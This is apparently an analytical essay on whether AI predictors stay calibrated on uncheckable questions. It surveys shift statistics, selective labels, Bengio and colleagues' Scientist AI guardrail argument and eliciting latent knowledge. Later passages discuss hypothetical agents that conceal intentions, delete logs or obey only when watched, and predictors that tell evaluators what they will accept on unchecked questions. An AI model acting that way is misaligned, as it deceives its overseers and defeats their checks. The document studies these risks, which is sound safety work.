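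Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a guarantee for yes/no questions that makes no assumption about how answers depend on features. The method sorts *n* checked questions into *B* groups by the predictor's score, and replaces each score with the weighted share of true answers in its group. Suppose the evaluator knows the weights exactly, and they all lie between *L* and *U*, with *L* above zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, every group's new figure is within

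*c* · (*U*/*L*)² · √(*B* ln(6*B*/α) / (2*n*))

of the true rate for that group among the target questions, where *c* is a fixed constant and *n* must be large enough. In the example, *U*/*L* is 8/0.22 = 36, and its square is 1,296. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, making up for this factor would take about 1.7 million times as many checked questions. The effective sample size in the same example fell only by a factor of six or seven. The guarantee is so much more pessimistic because it has to hold for every distribution with weights in that range.

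When the evaluator has to estimate the weights, Gupta and colleagues can guarantee calibration only as the amount of data grows without limit, and only if the estimates converge on the true weights. They call the problem "hopeless" when the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily. They also prove that temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all of a model's log-odds by one number, cannot have a distribution-free guarantee even when there is no shift.

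Weighting can work well when the conditions hold by design. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested the margins of error around the predictions of a world model, a system that predicts what will happen when a robot acts. The experimenters wanted margins that contained the true result 90% of the time, and they shifted the mix of robot movements in controlled steps. In one comparison, the threshold that covered 90% of the source cases covered only 55% to 56% of the target cases. With estimated weights, coverage rose to between 90.6% and 91.8%. The margins got wider as the weights became more unequal, reflecting the same loss of effective sample size as in the example above.

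### Kinds of question that nobody has checked

The weight can't be calculated for a kind of question with no checked examples, because it would be a positive frequency divided by zero. If the record in the example had contained 1,000 easy questions and no hard ones, it would have shown zero overconfidence and given no way to estimate the 0.16. There may be no checked examples of the kinds of question that matter most for a guardrail, such as those about the intentions of a new type of AI agent or about harms that nobody has ever allowed to happen.

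Missing overlap is easy to overlook, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows. Afrin and Shihab asked language models for the probability that another model's answer was correct, and tried to carry corrections of those probabilities from one task to another by weighting. On an artificial shift, where they knew the right weights, their weighting method cut the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, practically the same as with exact weights (0.257). On real changes of task, such as from mathematics problems to summaries, the score was 0.362 both with and without weighting.

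The classifier meant to supply the weights could tell the two tasks apart almost perfectly from the words in the questions. Every mathematics problem therefore looked about equally unlike a summary, and once Afrin and Shihab had capped the largest weights, all the weights were nearly the same. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which on its own would suggest that the correction was working well, even though it was doing nothing. They limit their diagnosis to the word-based description they used, since a different description of the questions might reveal overlap between the tasks.

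Choosing a description is difficult, and it is the reference-class problem in statistical form. If an evaluator describes each question in full detail, no two questions are alike. Covariate shift then holds trivially, because no description appears in both sets, but there is no overlap. A coarse description such as "hard" or "about motives" gives plenty of overlap. But the hard questions that resolve may differ from the hard questions that don't, and then covariate shift fails. The evaluator needs a description that is coarse enough for overlap and fine enough for covariate shift, and can't tell from the checked answers whether they have found one.

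A predictor that does well on checked questions can fail on unchecked ones even when the two sets look similar and the relation between question and answer stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points spaced a tiny distance apart on a line. The odd-numbered points are checked and all have the correct label 0, while the even-numbered points are unchecked and all have the correct label 1. The two sets are spread along the line in almost the same way. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels, and a very simple rule fits either set perfectly on its own. But a rule that fits the checked points gets nearly every unchecked point wrong.

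Giving every point a small chance of appearing in both sets would technically restore overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that this wouldn't solve the problem, because the learner would need to see the same points repeatedly before the shared labels helped. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions about how the two sets are related, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible questions grows. Their positive results require strong prior knowledge about the task.

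### When the answer affects whether anyone learns it

Even with perfect overlap, the covariate shift assumption fails if a question's chance of being resolved depends on its answer, as with the employees who confessed. Weighting by kind of question can't correct this, because the answers to checked and unchecked questions differ systematically even within the same kind.

Suppose investigators want to know whether AI agents are hiding something, and they can see whether each agent deleted its logs. In the resolved cases, half of the agents were hiding something. Of those, 80% had deleted their logs, compared with 20% of the others. A predictor trained on these cases assigns an 80% probability that an agent is hiding something if its logs are gone and 20% if they are intact, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the resolved cases. In the unresolved cases, 68% of the agents had deleted their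 logs.

Deleted logs may make a case harder to resolve whether or not the agent is hiding something. This is covariate shift, so the predictor's probabilities of 80% for deleted logs and 20% for intact ones are still correct, and about 61% of the unresolved agents are hiding something. Alternatively, agents that are hiding something may be harder to catch whether or not they delete logs. The share of agents hiding something then changes, but those agents still delete logs 80% of the time, and the others 20% of the time. Since 68% of the unresolved agents have deleted logs, 80% of the unresolved agents must be hiding something (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%). By Bayes' rule, the correct probabilities are now 94% for deleted logs and 50% for intact ones, but the predictor still gives 80% and 20%.

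| Unresolved cases | Deleted logs make cases hard to resolve | Concealment makes cases hard to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hiding something | 61% | 80% |
| ... among those with deleted logs | 80% | 94% |
| ... among those with intact logs | 20% | 50% |

The right-hand column is an example of what statisticians call label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the features that go with each answer stay the same. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) links label shift to cases in which the answer causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Questions about hidden intentions fit that pattern, since the intention causes the behaviour. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) correct for the shift by weighting each checked question by its answer instead of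 its features. They can estimate those weights from the features of the unchecked questions, much as the calculation above recovered the 80%.

A correction exists for either situation, but the evaluator has to know which one they are in, and the checked answers and the visible features of the unchecked cases are identical in both columns of the table. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. Even someone with complete knowledge of the source data and the target questions can determine a classifier's accuracy on the target only if their assumptions uniquely determine the probability of each answer there given the question. Estimating a predictor's accuracy in a new domain is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for that domain. Any method that is right under covariate shift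 will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

Afrin and Shihab give a very short proof that the error can be large. Suppose all the target questions look identical, and that 25% of the statements are true in one world and 75% in another. Any procedure without target answers gets the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same number in both. If that number is 50%, it is off by 25 points in each world, and any other number is off by more in one of them. Ben-David and colleagues found a similar problem with weighting. Some pairs of tasks look identical from the available data, yet weighting greatly improves the results in one and makes them much worse in the other. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that nobody can verify covariate shift or label shift without answers from the target set.

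These theorems allow for methods that work on most of the shifts met in practice, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose one themselves. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of checked cases above it equals the accuracy on those cases. They then estimate accuracy on the unlabeled cases as the share above the same threshold. On image-recognition benchmarks and other datasets, with changes such as blurred pictures or unfamiliar subgroups, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the researchers could establish this only because they had the answers for the target sets, and they stress that the method must fail on some shifts. Nobody can check whether it fails on questions that will never resolve.

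A few answers from the target set help a lot when they can be obtained. In the study of language-model judges, a correction fitted to 16 answers from the new task lowered the Brier score by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.052 for a weighted correction of the same type fitted to answers from the old task.

### Outcomes seen only for allowed actions

A guardrail that blocks actions creates a problem that researchers first studied in courts and hospitals. In the bail example from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Researchers can therefore test an algorithm's predictions only on released defendants, who are not a random sample of all defendants.

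Jailed defendants can differ from released ones who have the same age, charge and criminal record, because the judge may have noticed something that the file doesn't contain, such as a relative who came to court and promised to help. Released defendants are then safer than jailed ones with identical files, so covariate shift fails for the recorded features. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. It assumes a limit on how much the hidden factors matter and calculates the range of performance consistent with that limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range of possible results when the decision maker had information the algorithm lacked. It gets a single estimate if the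 decision depends on nothing relevant beyond the recorded features and every type of case has some chance of either decision.

Guardrails tend to satisfy one of these conditions and violate the other. If a guardrail blocks every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the decision depends only on a recorded number, so no hidden information distorts the record. But no action above the threshold goes ahead, so there is no overlap there. If human reviewers can overrule the guardrail, some actions above the threshold go ahead, but they will probably be ones the reviewers had unrecorded reasons to think safe. The outcomes will then make the guardrail's risk estimates look too high.

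Letting a random fraction of suspicious actions through, as with the software patches earlier, satisfies both conditions. Suppose a guardrail flags 4,000 actions, each with an estimated 30% risk of harm, and operators allow a random 5% of them. They would see about 200 outcomes, each representing 20 flagged actions, and could estimate the true harm rate to within about 6 percentage points. If the 30% estimate was right, they would have allowed about 60 harmful actions to learn this.

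De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often can't deal with selective labels, even if the data include everything relevant. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases where experts consistently make the same decision. But this treats the experts' agreement as evidence about outcomes they never saw, and they may all be wrong in the same way.

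### Bounds without assumptions

An evaluator can bound a predictor's calibration error without assuming anything about the unchecked statements. Suppose a predictor gives 90% to each of 1,000 statements, and the evaluator checks 600 of them and finds that 540, or 90%, are true. If none of the other 400 are true, the overall rate is 540/1,000 = 54%. If all 400 are true, the rate is 940/1,000 = 94%. The predictor could therefore be overconfident by as much as 36 points or underconfident by as much as 4. This range is 40 points wide because 40% of the statements are unchecked, so checking 6,000 statements out of 10,000 would leave it just as wide.

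Assumptions about the unchecked statements narrow the range. If the evaluator assumes that between 70% and 100% of them are true, then between 280 and 400 are true, and the overall rate lies between 82% and 94%.

| Assumption about the 400 unchecked statements | True among all 1,000 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% to 94% | −4 to 36 points |
| 70% to 100% are true | 82% to 94% | −4 to 8 points |
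| 90% are true, as among the checked ones | 90% | 0 |

The overall range makes the record look more informative than it is, because it includes 600 statements whose answers the evaluator already knows. For the 400 unchecked statements alone, the range is 0% to 100% without assumptions. With the assumption it is 70% to 100%, which only restates the assumption. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) contains a related result for methods that output a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Without added assumptions about how the two domains are related, a set that is valid in the worst case has to include almost every possible answer.

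The same arithmetic is more useful in reverse, to work out what someone must assume to reach a given conclusion. For the overconfidence on all 1,000 statements to be no more than 5 points, at least 850 must be true. Of the checked statements, 540 are true, so at least 310 of the other 400, or 77.5%, must be true as well. An evaluator can then look for evidence on that figure, for instance from noisy substitutes for the missing answers.

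## The argument that one inference procedure answers both kinds of question

An evaluator who needs at least 310 of 400 unchecked statements to be true might expect this because of how the predictor reaches its answers. If it uses the same procedure for every question, and its checked answers have been right, then the procedure works and should work on the rest too. We trust pocket calculators for this reason. Someone who has tested one on a few dozen multiplications they can do by hand will believe its answer to 48,317 × 90,562, because it uses the same procedure for longer numbers.

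A good argument of this sort would raise the 0.75 ceiling in the earlier Bayesian example. To do so, it must show that the procedure is shared and that any fault that would spoil the unchecked answers would also show up in the checked ones. A calculator that keeps only eight digits gets short sums right but gets the product above wrong, because the answer has ten digits.

### Instruments used where nobody can check them

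In January 1610 Galileo pointed his telescope at Jupiter and found four small bodies he took to be moons. Nobody could go there to check, but anyone could test a telescope by pointing it at a ship on the horizon and waiting for the ship to arrive. Galileo had shown this to Venetian officials from a bell tower the previous August, and they saw ships about two hours before the naked eye could make them out.

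Some people trusted the telescope on Earth but not for the sky. Martin Horky, who was in Bologna when Galileo showed the instrument there in 1610, wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonders below but deceived in the heavens, where it made some single stars look double. The objection was reasonable, because Aristotelian physics taught that the heavens consist of a different kind of matter, and early lenses produced false images that were harder to spot on a star than on a familiar tower.

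The case for Jupiter's moons was still good. Light from Jupiter passes through the same lenses as light from a ship, and a flaw in the lenses would have appeared wherever the telescope pointed. The four moons appeared only beside Jupiter and changed places from night to night in regular periods. Other observers saw them through other telescopes. In 1611 Kepler published a theory of how lenses form images that didn't depend on whether the object was on Earth.

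The same reasoning has also failed, and Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), contains several examples. A thermometer maker marks the level of the mercury at two temperatures that nature reproduces reliably, such as the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water, and divides the space between the marks evenly. The maker can easily continue the divisions past those marks. In the 1730s Johann Georg Gmelin, travelling in Siberia, read about −120 °F on a mercury thermometer. Mercury shrinks when it freezes, at about −38 °F, and this caused most of the low reading. Gmelin could not have discovered the problem from the thermometer's behaviour on milder days.

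In the 1780s, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He linked his scale to Fahrenheit's at lower temperatures and assumed the same relation held at higher ones. He put the melting point of silver above 4,700 °F, when it is actually about 1,760 °F.

In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. Their makers had adjusted them to agree at the fixed points, but they drifted apart at high temperatures. Their agreement at the fixed points was therefore no evidence about their readings at other temperatures. Likewise, if developers adjust a predictor's probabilities until they match the checked answers, that match is no evidence about its probabilities on uncheckable questions.

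Physicists did extend the scale. According to Chang, they wanted a new method to agree with the old one over the range where both worked, and they compared several methods based on different physical effects, such as the expansion of platinum, the pressure of air, and the amount of ice melted by hot metal. Wedgwood's figures were far out of line with the others.

An evaluator who makes this argument about a predictor has to know what the shared procedure is. A language model uses the same weights for every question, but that doesn't guarantee equally coherent answers to all of them, as an experiment in *Latent Coherence* illustrates. The experiment compared each model's direct answer to a question with the answer implied by its own probabilities for a hidden factor, and the two should match. When the question stated every number and came down to a calculation, no model's average gap exceeded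 0.055 in log-odds. On questions about claims with several linked parts, where the text described the sources' reliability only in words, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80, or about 20 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The use of words instead of numbers doesn't explain this by itself, since the same model's gap was only 0.11 on fault-diagnosis questions that also used words.

### From documents to probabilities of hidden facts

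Bengio and colleagues describe the shared procedure more specifically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor approximates a single posterior over every statement in its language, so its answers about a hidden intention and about rain would both follow from the same prior and data by Bayes' rule.

The argument starts with the training data, which a pipeline converts from raw sources into two kinds of record. It stores direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven statements as facts. It stores everything else as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, an FAQ on the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record only that the FAQ contained this claim in 2025.

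If the pipeline marks a false claim as a fact, the mistake would be hard to undo. The posterior treats every record as certain, so it gives the claim a probability of 1, and longer training only moves the Predictor's estimate closer to 1. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind, and recommend data-quality checks and more frequent abstention. They say what the pipeline must achieve but don't supply an algorithm, and it isn't obvious which statements should count as facts. One of their examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but scientists concluded them from many measurements, and somebody has to decide which conclusions are safe enough to store as facts.

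The next step concerns everything that the pipeline did not store as a fact. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there is no ground truth for most of the topics people would like the AI to make predictions about, such as what people want, psychology and history. There are only claims, which often contradict each other. He proposes making the Predictor assign a probability to each claim. To explain why a document says X, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the document, and one of them must be "X is true". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data.

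Bengio and colleagues make this argument in reply to an objection they raise themselves. Outside mathematics and formal science, the dataset will contain few verified facts, so the Predictor might never learn how to answer factual questions there. They reply that the truth of every claim is treated as a hidden statement, so the Predictor gets practice at judging truth even in fields where no verified facts have been recorded.

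A small example shows how someone can learn what is true from claims alone. Three inspectors each report whether thousands of sealed pumps are faulty, and nobody opens a pump. Inspectors A and B agree on 74% of the pumps, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Suppose their mistakes are independent and equally common on good and faulty pumps. Then only two sets of accuracies for A, B and C fit these figures: 90%, 80% and 70%, or 10%, 20% and 30%. If we assume that inspectors are right more often than wrong, the first set is correct. If half the pumps are faulty, a pump that all three call faulty then has a 99% chance of being faulty. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method of this type in 1979, for clinicians who disagree about patients.

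The Predictor also uses the same words for a source's claim, which it observes, and for the hidden fact, which it infers, with a marker to show which is meant. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give the hidden statements their ordinary meaning. A statement such as "compound C is toxic" has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with statements that imply or contradict it, and with any measurements. If the Predictor gave the phrase a private meaning, it would need extra complexity to fit all this evidence, and training favours simpler explanations.

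### Why past and future should follow the same rules

A causal model in this framework gives each statement an equation that determines whether it is true from other statements and random noise. Under Requirement 3.32, every statement about the future must share its equation with some statement about the past. For example, a model must use the same equation for rain in 2030 as for rain in 2020. The Predictor may revise its estimate of which equation is right as it gets more data, but it can't use a model in which the equation changes on some date.

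The requirement rules out hypotheses like "grue" by stipulation. This is reasonable because, as Hume saw, every predictor needs some such assumption. But the requirement doesn't determine which past statements should share an equation with a given future one. If someone asks whether a new type of AI agent will deceive its users, the relevant equation might be the one for earlier AI agents or the one for human employees under pressure. This is the reference-class problem again, and here the prior and the data have to settle it.

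The requirement also concerns only time. Sharing equations between past and future doesn't help explain why an employee deleted some files last year, because that question is about the past. The hidden motive is connected to the observed facts through the employee's behaviour, what people said about it, and the Predictor's general theory of how motives lead to behaviour.

Finding the right equations is hard because different causal models can fit the same observations. If people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Doctors settle such questions with experiments, which the Predictor can't run because it doesn't act. But its dataset would contain the results of past experiments, and Bengio and colleagues would let software around the Predictor look up information and use other tools under audited rules. However, there are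 far fewer experiments on hidden intentions than on drugs.

### Facts or opinions

A Predictor can explain claims without referring to the facts. To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues rely on Assumption 4.10, that with enough data the most probable causal models will typically give hidden facts a central role. They give several reasons for this assumption. What people believe usually depends on how the world is, so facts come earlier in the chain of causes. One fact can explain what many people said in many places, whereas a model without it has to explain each remark separately. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two people can make contradictory claims.

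This can go wrong. Suppose the inspectors never looked at the pumps, and each copied the verdicts from the same maintenance log with occasional slips. Their rates of agreement could be exactly as before, and the hidden variable that explains them would be the log. If the log is right about 60% of the pumps, inspector A is right about 58% of them, although the calculation puts A's accuracy at 90%. A pump that all three call faulty has about a 60% chance of being faulty, but the calculation still gives 99%.

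Opening a few dozen pumps would expose the mistake. In a large dataset, repair records or the physics of pumps might expose it too, and the idea that the Predictor will eventually learn the facts depends on the data containing such evidence. That is plausible for chemistry or engineering but less so for motives, where most of the evidence is people's opinions, many of which come from the same stereotypes. The Predictor might then learn what observers usually conclude about a person and treat it as the person's motive. Bengio and colleagues describe Assumption 4.10 as something to validate and don't claim to have proved it.

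Under Assumption 4.11, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor should not confidently exclude the intended reading of a question unless the data rule it out. Suppose someone asks whether an AI agent's plan is "harmful", and the plan has a 40% chance of doing harm on one reading of the word and 2% on another. A Predictor that assigns the two readings equal probability should answer 21%. One that assigns all its probability to the narrower reading will answer 2%, and it may be perfectly calibrated about harm in that sense.

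Bengio and colleagues support the assumption with the competence of existing language models. They add that this competence doesn't guarantee that a hidden statement refers to what its words suggest, so they also rely on the constraints from paraphrases, contradictions and measurements. These constraints are weakest for statements that few other statements bear on.

### Caution, and claims about the posterior

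Bengio and colleagues count an answer as a failure at level ρ if the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior probability is less extreme. If ρ is 0.1, the Predictor fails when it gives a statement a probability above 95% and the posterior is below 90%, or when it gives a probability below 5% and the posterior is above 10%. They call a Predictor "epistemically cautious" if such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

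According to Proposition 4.14, the Predictor will be cautious in this sense. The proof is very short and depends entirely on Assumption 4.13, under which the share of deployment questions with a gap of any given size between the Predictor and the posterior shrinks to zero as training continues. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2, which is 5 percentage points in the example, so the share of failures must shrink to zero too.

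A guardrail needs caution at a very small ρ. If it allows an action with an estimated risk of 0.5% and a posterior risk of 3%, it violates caution at ρ = 0.02 but not at ρ = 0.1. The proof guarantees caution at ρ = 0.02 only once the Predictor is within one percentage point of the posterior on nearly all questions, and Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much training that would take.

Claim 4.18 is the most direct attempt to deal with questions that nobody can check. Nobody can observe whether an agent intends to deceive its users. But "the posterior probability that this agent intends to deceive its users is below 5%" is a mathematical statement, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. With enough computation, someone could work out whether the statement is true or false. Bengio and colleagues therefore include such statements among those the predictor should be trained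 to judge correctly, even if no human ever writes one down.

The claim lets a guardrail use the Predictor's estimate with a safety margin. Suppose the Predictor is within one percentage point of the posterior on all but a small share of questions. If it gives the agent a 3% chance of intending to deceive, the posterior is almost certainly between 2% and 4%, so the operators can rely on it being below 5%.

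The argument replaces an uncheckable question about the agent with a question about a calculation. The calculation has an answer in principle, but it is far too large to carry out, so nobody can compare the Predictor's answer with the correct one. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to quantify how far limited computation makes a Predictor fall short of the posterior, and the margin depends on that shortfall. Even if they could measure the shortfall, the result would show what someone with this prior and these data should believe about the agent, and that belief could be mistaken.

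### What the argument takes for granted

The argument meets the evaluator's problem at two points, and at both it contains an assumption where the evaluator wanted evidence.

Assumption 4.13 covers whatever questions people ask in deployment. If many of them concern hidden intentions, the assumption already includes the premise that the Predictor gets close to the posterior on hidden intentions. A good record on checked questions wouldn't establish this, because covariate shift is a problem for the Predictor as it is for any other. Bengio and colleagues describe the network's direct answers as fast but possibly incoherent, and brittle on questions unlike those in training.

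Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by requiring a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question, checkable or not. A Predictor that was perfect on questions about rain but wrong about intentions would not be at the minimum. But real training stops before the minimum, and a small average loss can coexist with large errors on a few kinds of question. For example, if the loss is the squared gap between the Predictor and the posterior, an average loss of 0.0001 over all questions means a typical gap of one percentage point. If the questions a guardrail relies on had 1% of the training weight and accounted for all of that loss, the typical gap on them would be ten points. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to have at least some fixed share of the training weight, which limits these errors, and a larger share limits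 them further.

An opponent may also influence which questions come up in deployment. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a clever agent could search for proposals on which a separate guardrail gives the wrong answer, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. Mistakes that are rare among ordinary questions could then be common among the ones the guardrail has to judge. He proposes that the Predictor also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and that the system reject questions where the estimated reliability is low. This would help if the estimates are good, but an estimate for a question about a hidden intention is just as hard to check as the original answer.

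The other assumption is that the posterior is a good guide to the world, which it may not be if the prior is bad or the data are limited. Bengio and colleagues assume that the class of models includes a correct one, and that the growing dataset eventually reveals everything about the causal models that observable statements could reveal. Two models that agree about everything observable but disagree about something hidden will therefore keep the relative probability they had in the prior.

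Suppose two models explain why an AI agent obeys its operators. In the first, it accepts their rules, and in the second, it expects them to catch it if it disobeys. If the two predict the same observable behaviour and the prior favours the first by 3 to 1, the posterior probability that the agent obeys only out of fear stays at 25%, however much data arrives. With a prior of 99 to 1, it stays at 1% on the same data. Both posteriors count as honest in the paper's sense, and their records on checkable questions would be identical, but a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the agent under the first prior and allow it under the second. Since the prior favours models with shorter descriptions, the result would depend on which explanation is shorter to write down. Real models of an agent usually differ in some predictions, such as how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching, and evidence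 on those points would change the ratio.

### Objections and replies

One objection Bengio and colleagues answer is that their design takes a side on whether moral claims can be true. They reply that the pipeline records only that someone said torture is wrong, which everyone can accept. They don't promise that the Predictor would converge on the moral truth, and they limit the accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value. Anyone who asks a guardrail about "harm" must therefore first define what counts as harm, which they call a very difficult normative question.

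Another objection is that exact Bayesian inference is out of reach and real data are finite. The argument's proponents accept this and say their accuracy results hold in the limit of more data and computing power. Short of that limit, they would use safety margins and have the system abstain when it is very uncertain. These are sensible measures, but they don't help when the Predictor is wrong and registers no uncertainty.

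They also discuss whether a capable network might hold beliefs that its answers don't reflect. The Explainer is meant to state the reasons behind an answer in sentences, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those sentences. A plausible explanation that didn't support the conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. They admit this only partly solves the problem, because some of what the network represents may not be expressible in words. Their safety theorem is a separate argument and doesn't show that individual answers are accurate.

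The slower route, in which the Predictor averages over the Explainer's hidden statements, would be a useful check on the fast one. But the same Predictor supplies the probability of each hidden statement, so the check isn't independent like the comparison between platinum and air. If the Predictor is wrong about how deceptive agents behave, both routes will probably be wrong in the same direction.

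### Proposed tests and published results

In Remark 4.12, Bengio and colleagues call the assumptions about facts and meaning "modeling and engineering premises" and recommend testing them in any real system. They add in Remark 4.15 that the guarantee of caution covers most questions, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on some. They compare this to a well-established theory that fails when an experiment reaches conditions nobody had tried.

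The tests they suggest don't need the answers to hidden questions:

- The Predictor should give the same probability to a statement and to its paraphrase or translation.
- If one statement implies another, the Predictor should not give the first a higher probability. It should not be confident of two statements that contradict each other.
- It should distinguish a fact from a claim. "Compound C is toxic" and "A review article says that compound C is toxic" need different answers, and the probability of the first should depend on how good the evidence is.
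- Researchers can read the Explainer's hidden statements to see whether they refer to facts about the world or only to what people say.
- Factual questions should still work on topics where the training data contained almost nothing but claims.

A Predictor that had learned what informed people say would pass many consistency tests. It would give paraphrases similar probabilities and respect implications as far as informed people do. Comparing its probability for a fact with its probability that someone claims that fact would show whether the Predictor separates the two, but only cases with a known answer would show that its probability for the fact is right.

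The last test on the list comes closest to the evaluator's problem. Researchers could make it strict by removing every measurement from one branch of chemistry, training the Predictor only on what chemists wrote about it, and then comparing its factual answers with the removed measurements. Success would be evidence that the Predictor can infer facts from claims, but weaker evidence about motives, because chemists' claims are more closely tied to measurement than most opinions about other people are.

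Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the Scientist AI's objective and data, then measuring whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This would be much cheaper than training a Predictor from scratch, but they want to avoid starting this way in the real system because the language model would already have learned to imitate people.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release that accompanied the paper in July, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It mentions proposed experiments but no results. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero plans to use them to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

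In late November 2026, LawZero's research page contained no measurement of a trained Predictor on questions of either kind, though the page was incomplete, since it left out the July paper. The only experiments on it were by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, who disturbed the internal activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a text, either by blanking some of the activations or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. The researchers are concerned that a model might detect signs that it is in training. This matters for how far anyone can trust a test, but the study didn't involve a Predictor or measure calibration.

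## Predictors that answer honestly only where they are checked

Developers can correct only the answers they can check, which is the best reason to doubt that a good record carries over to uncheckable questions. Suppose training has produced a predictor that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct. On checkable questions the evaluators learn the truth, so the predictor gives true answers and earns an excellent record. On uncheckable questions it gives answers the evaluators would find convincing, and some of those are false. However many checkable questions it answered, its record would look the same as an honest predictor's.

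This is one way a predictor could become "reliable on checked questions only", the hypothesis that no amount of checking could rule out in the earlier Bayesian example. An evaluator who finds this plausible should give that hypothesis a prior above the 0.1 used there. If it and "reliable everywhere" both start at 0.3, trust on unchecked questions can't rise above 0.5.

### Ordinary error and learned approval

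Selective miscalibration can also be an honest error. Suppose that 40% of the employees who delete files in certain circumstances are hiding something, but a predictor puts the figure at 80%. It may have seen few such cases and have a wrong model of people. Or its model may correctly imply 40%, but training has taught it to state the 80% that suspicious evaluators would accept.

More data about employees would help only if the predictor's model is wrong. If training has tied the answers to the evaluators' views, a more capable predictor will just get better at working out those views. On unfamiliar questions a predictor can be wrong in either direction, and its developers can teach it to abstain when a question is unlike its training data. But a predictor tuned to its evaluators errs on the same questions as they do, and in the same direction. This can happen on subjects where its model is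 excellent, so a check for unfamiliar questions would not catch these errors.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem for a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Planning software searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may well contain the information that an action involves tampering, since it has to predict the resulting images, but people can't see this from the images. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the model to report such information when someone asks.

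Training on questions with known answers could produce an honest reporter, which answers according to its own model of the world, or an evaluator simulator, which gives the answers its evaluators would mark as correct. If someone has tampered with the cameras and the people are in danger, the honest reporter would answer that they are in danger. The simulator would answer that they are happy, because anyone who trusted the cameras would conclude that.

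Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a fact latent if the people asking about it can't observe it, whether or not the system can. For example, if a drone's operator receives the same laser-scanner data as the drone's software but can't make out any shapes in it, the shapes are latent for the operator, although the software may estimate them well.

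Friedl and colleagues represent a system's beliefs as a causal model, which lets them define honesty without settling whether machines really have beliefs. An answer is honest if it is the value that this model makes most probable, given what the system observes, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who wrongly calls a player offside because a usually reliable linesman made a mistake is honest but not truthful. They prove that the honest answers and the true answers are the same for a capable enough system with enough information. Rewarding true answers should therefore reward honesty too, at least on questions where the developers know the truth.

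### The weather reporter

Their running example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. During training the developers ask for one of these values and award one point if the answer matches the reading. The system may be able to infer sunshine from its effect on the readings, but nobody measures it, so the points can't depend on whether the sun shone.

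Suppose a report describes a dry day on which the temperature rose by only two degrees between dawn and mid-afternoon. Clear skies usually produce a larger rise, so a good model of the weather implies that it was cloudy. Suppose also that the developers, on their own, would call the day sunny because no rain fell.

| Question | Honest reporter | Evaluator simulator | Points in training |
|---|---|---|---|
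| What was the temperature at noon? | 11 °C | 11 °C | 1 each |
| Did it rain? | No | No | 1 each |
| Did the sun shine? | No | Yes | None, because nobody can check |

After ten thousand questions about the readings, each system has ten thousand points, and nothing in the scores favours one over the other.

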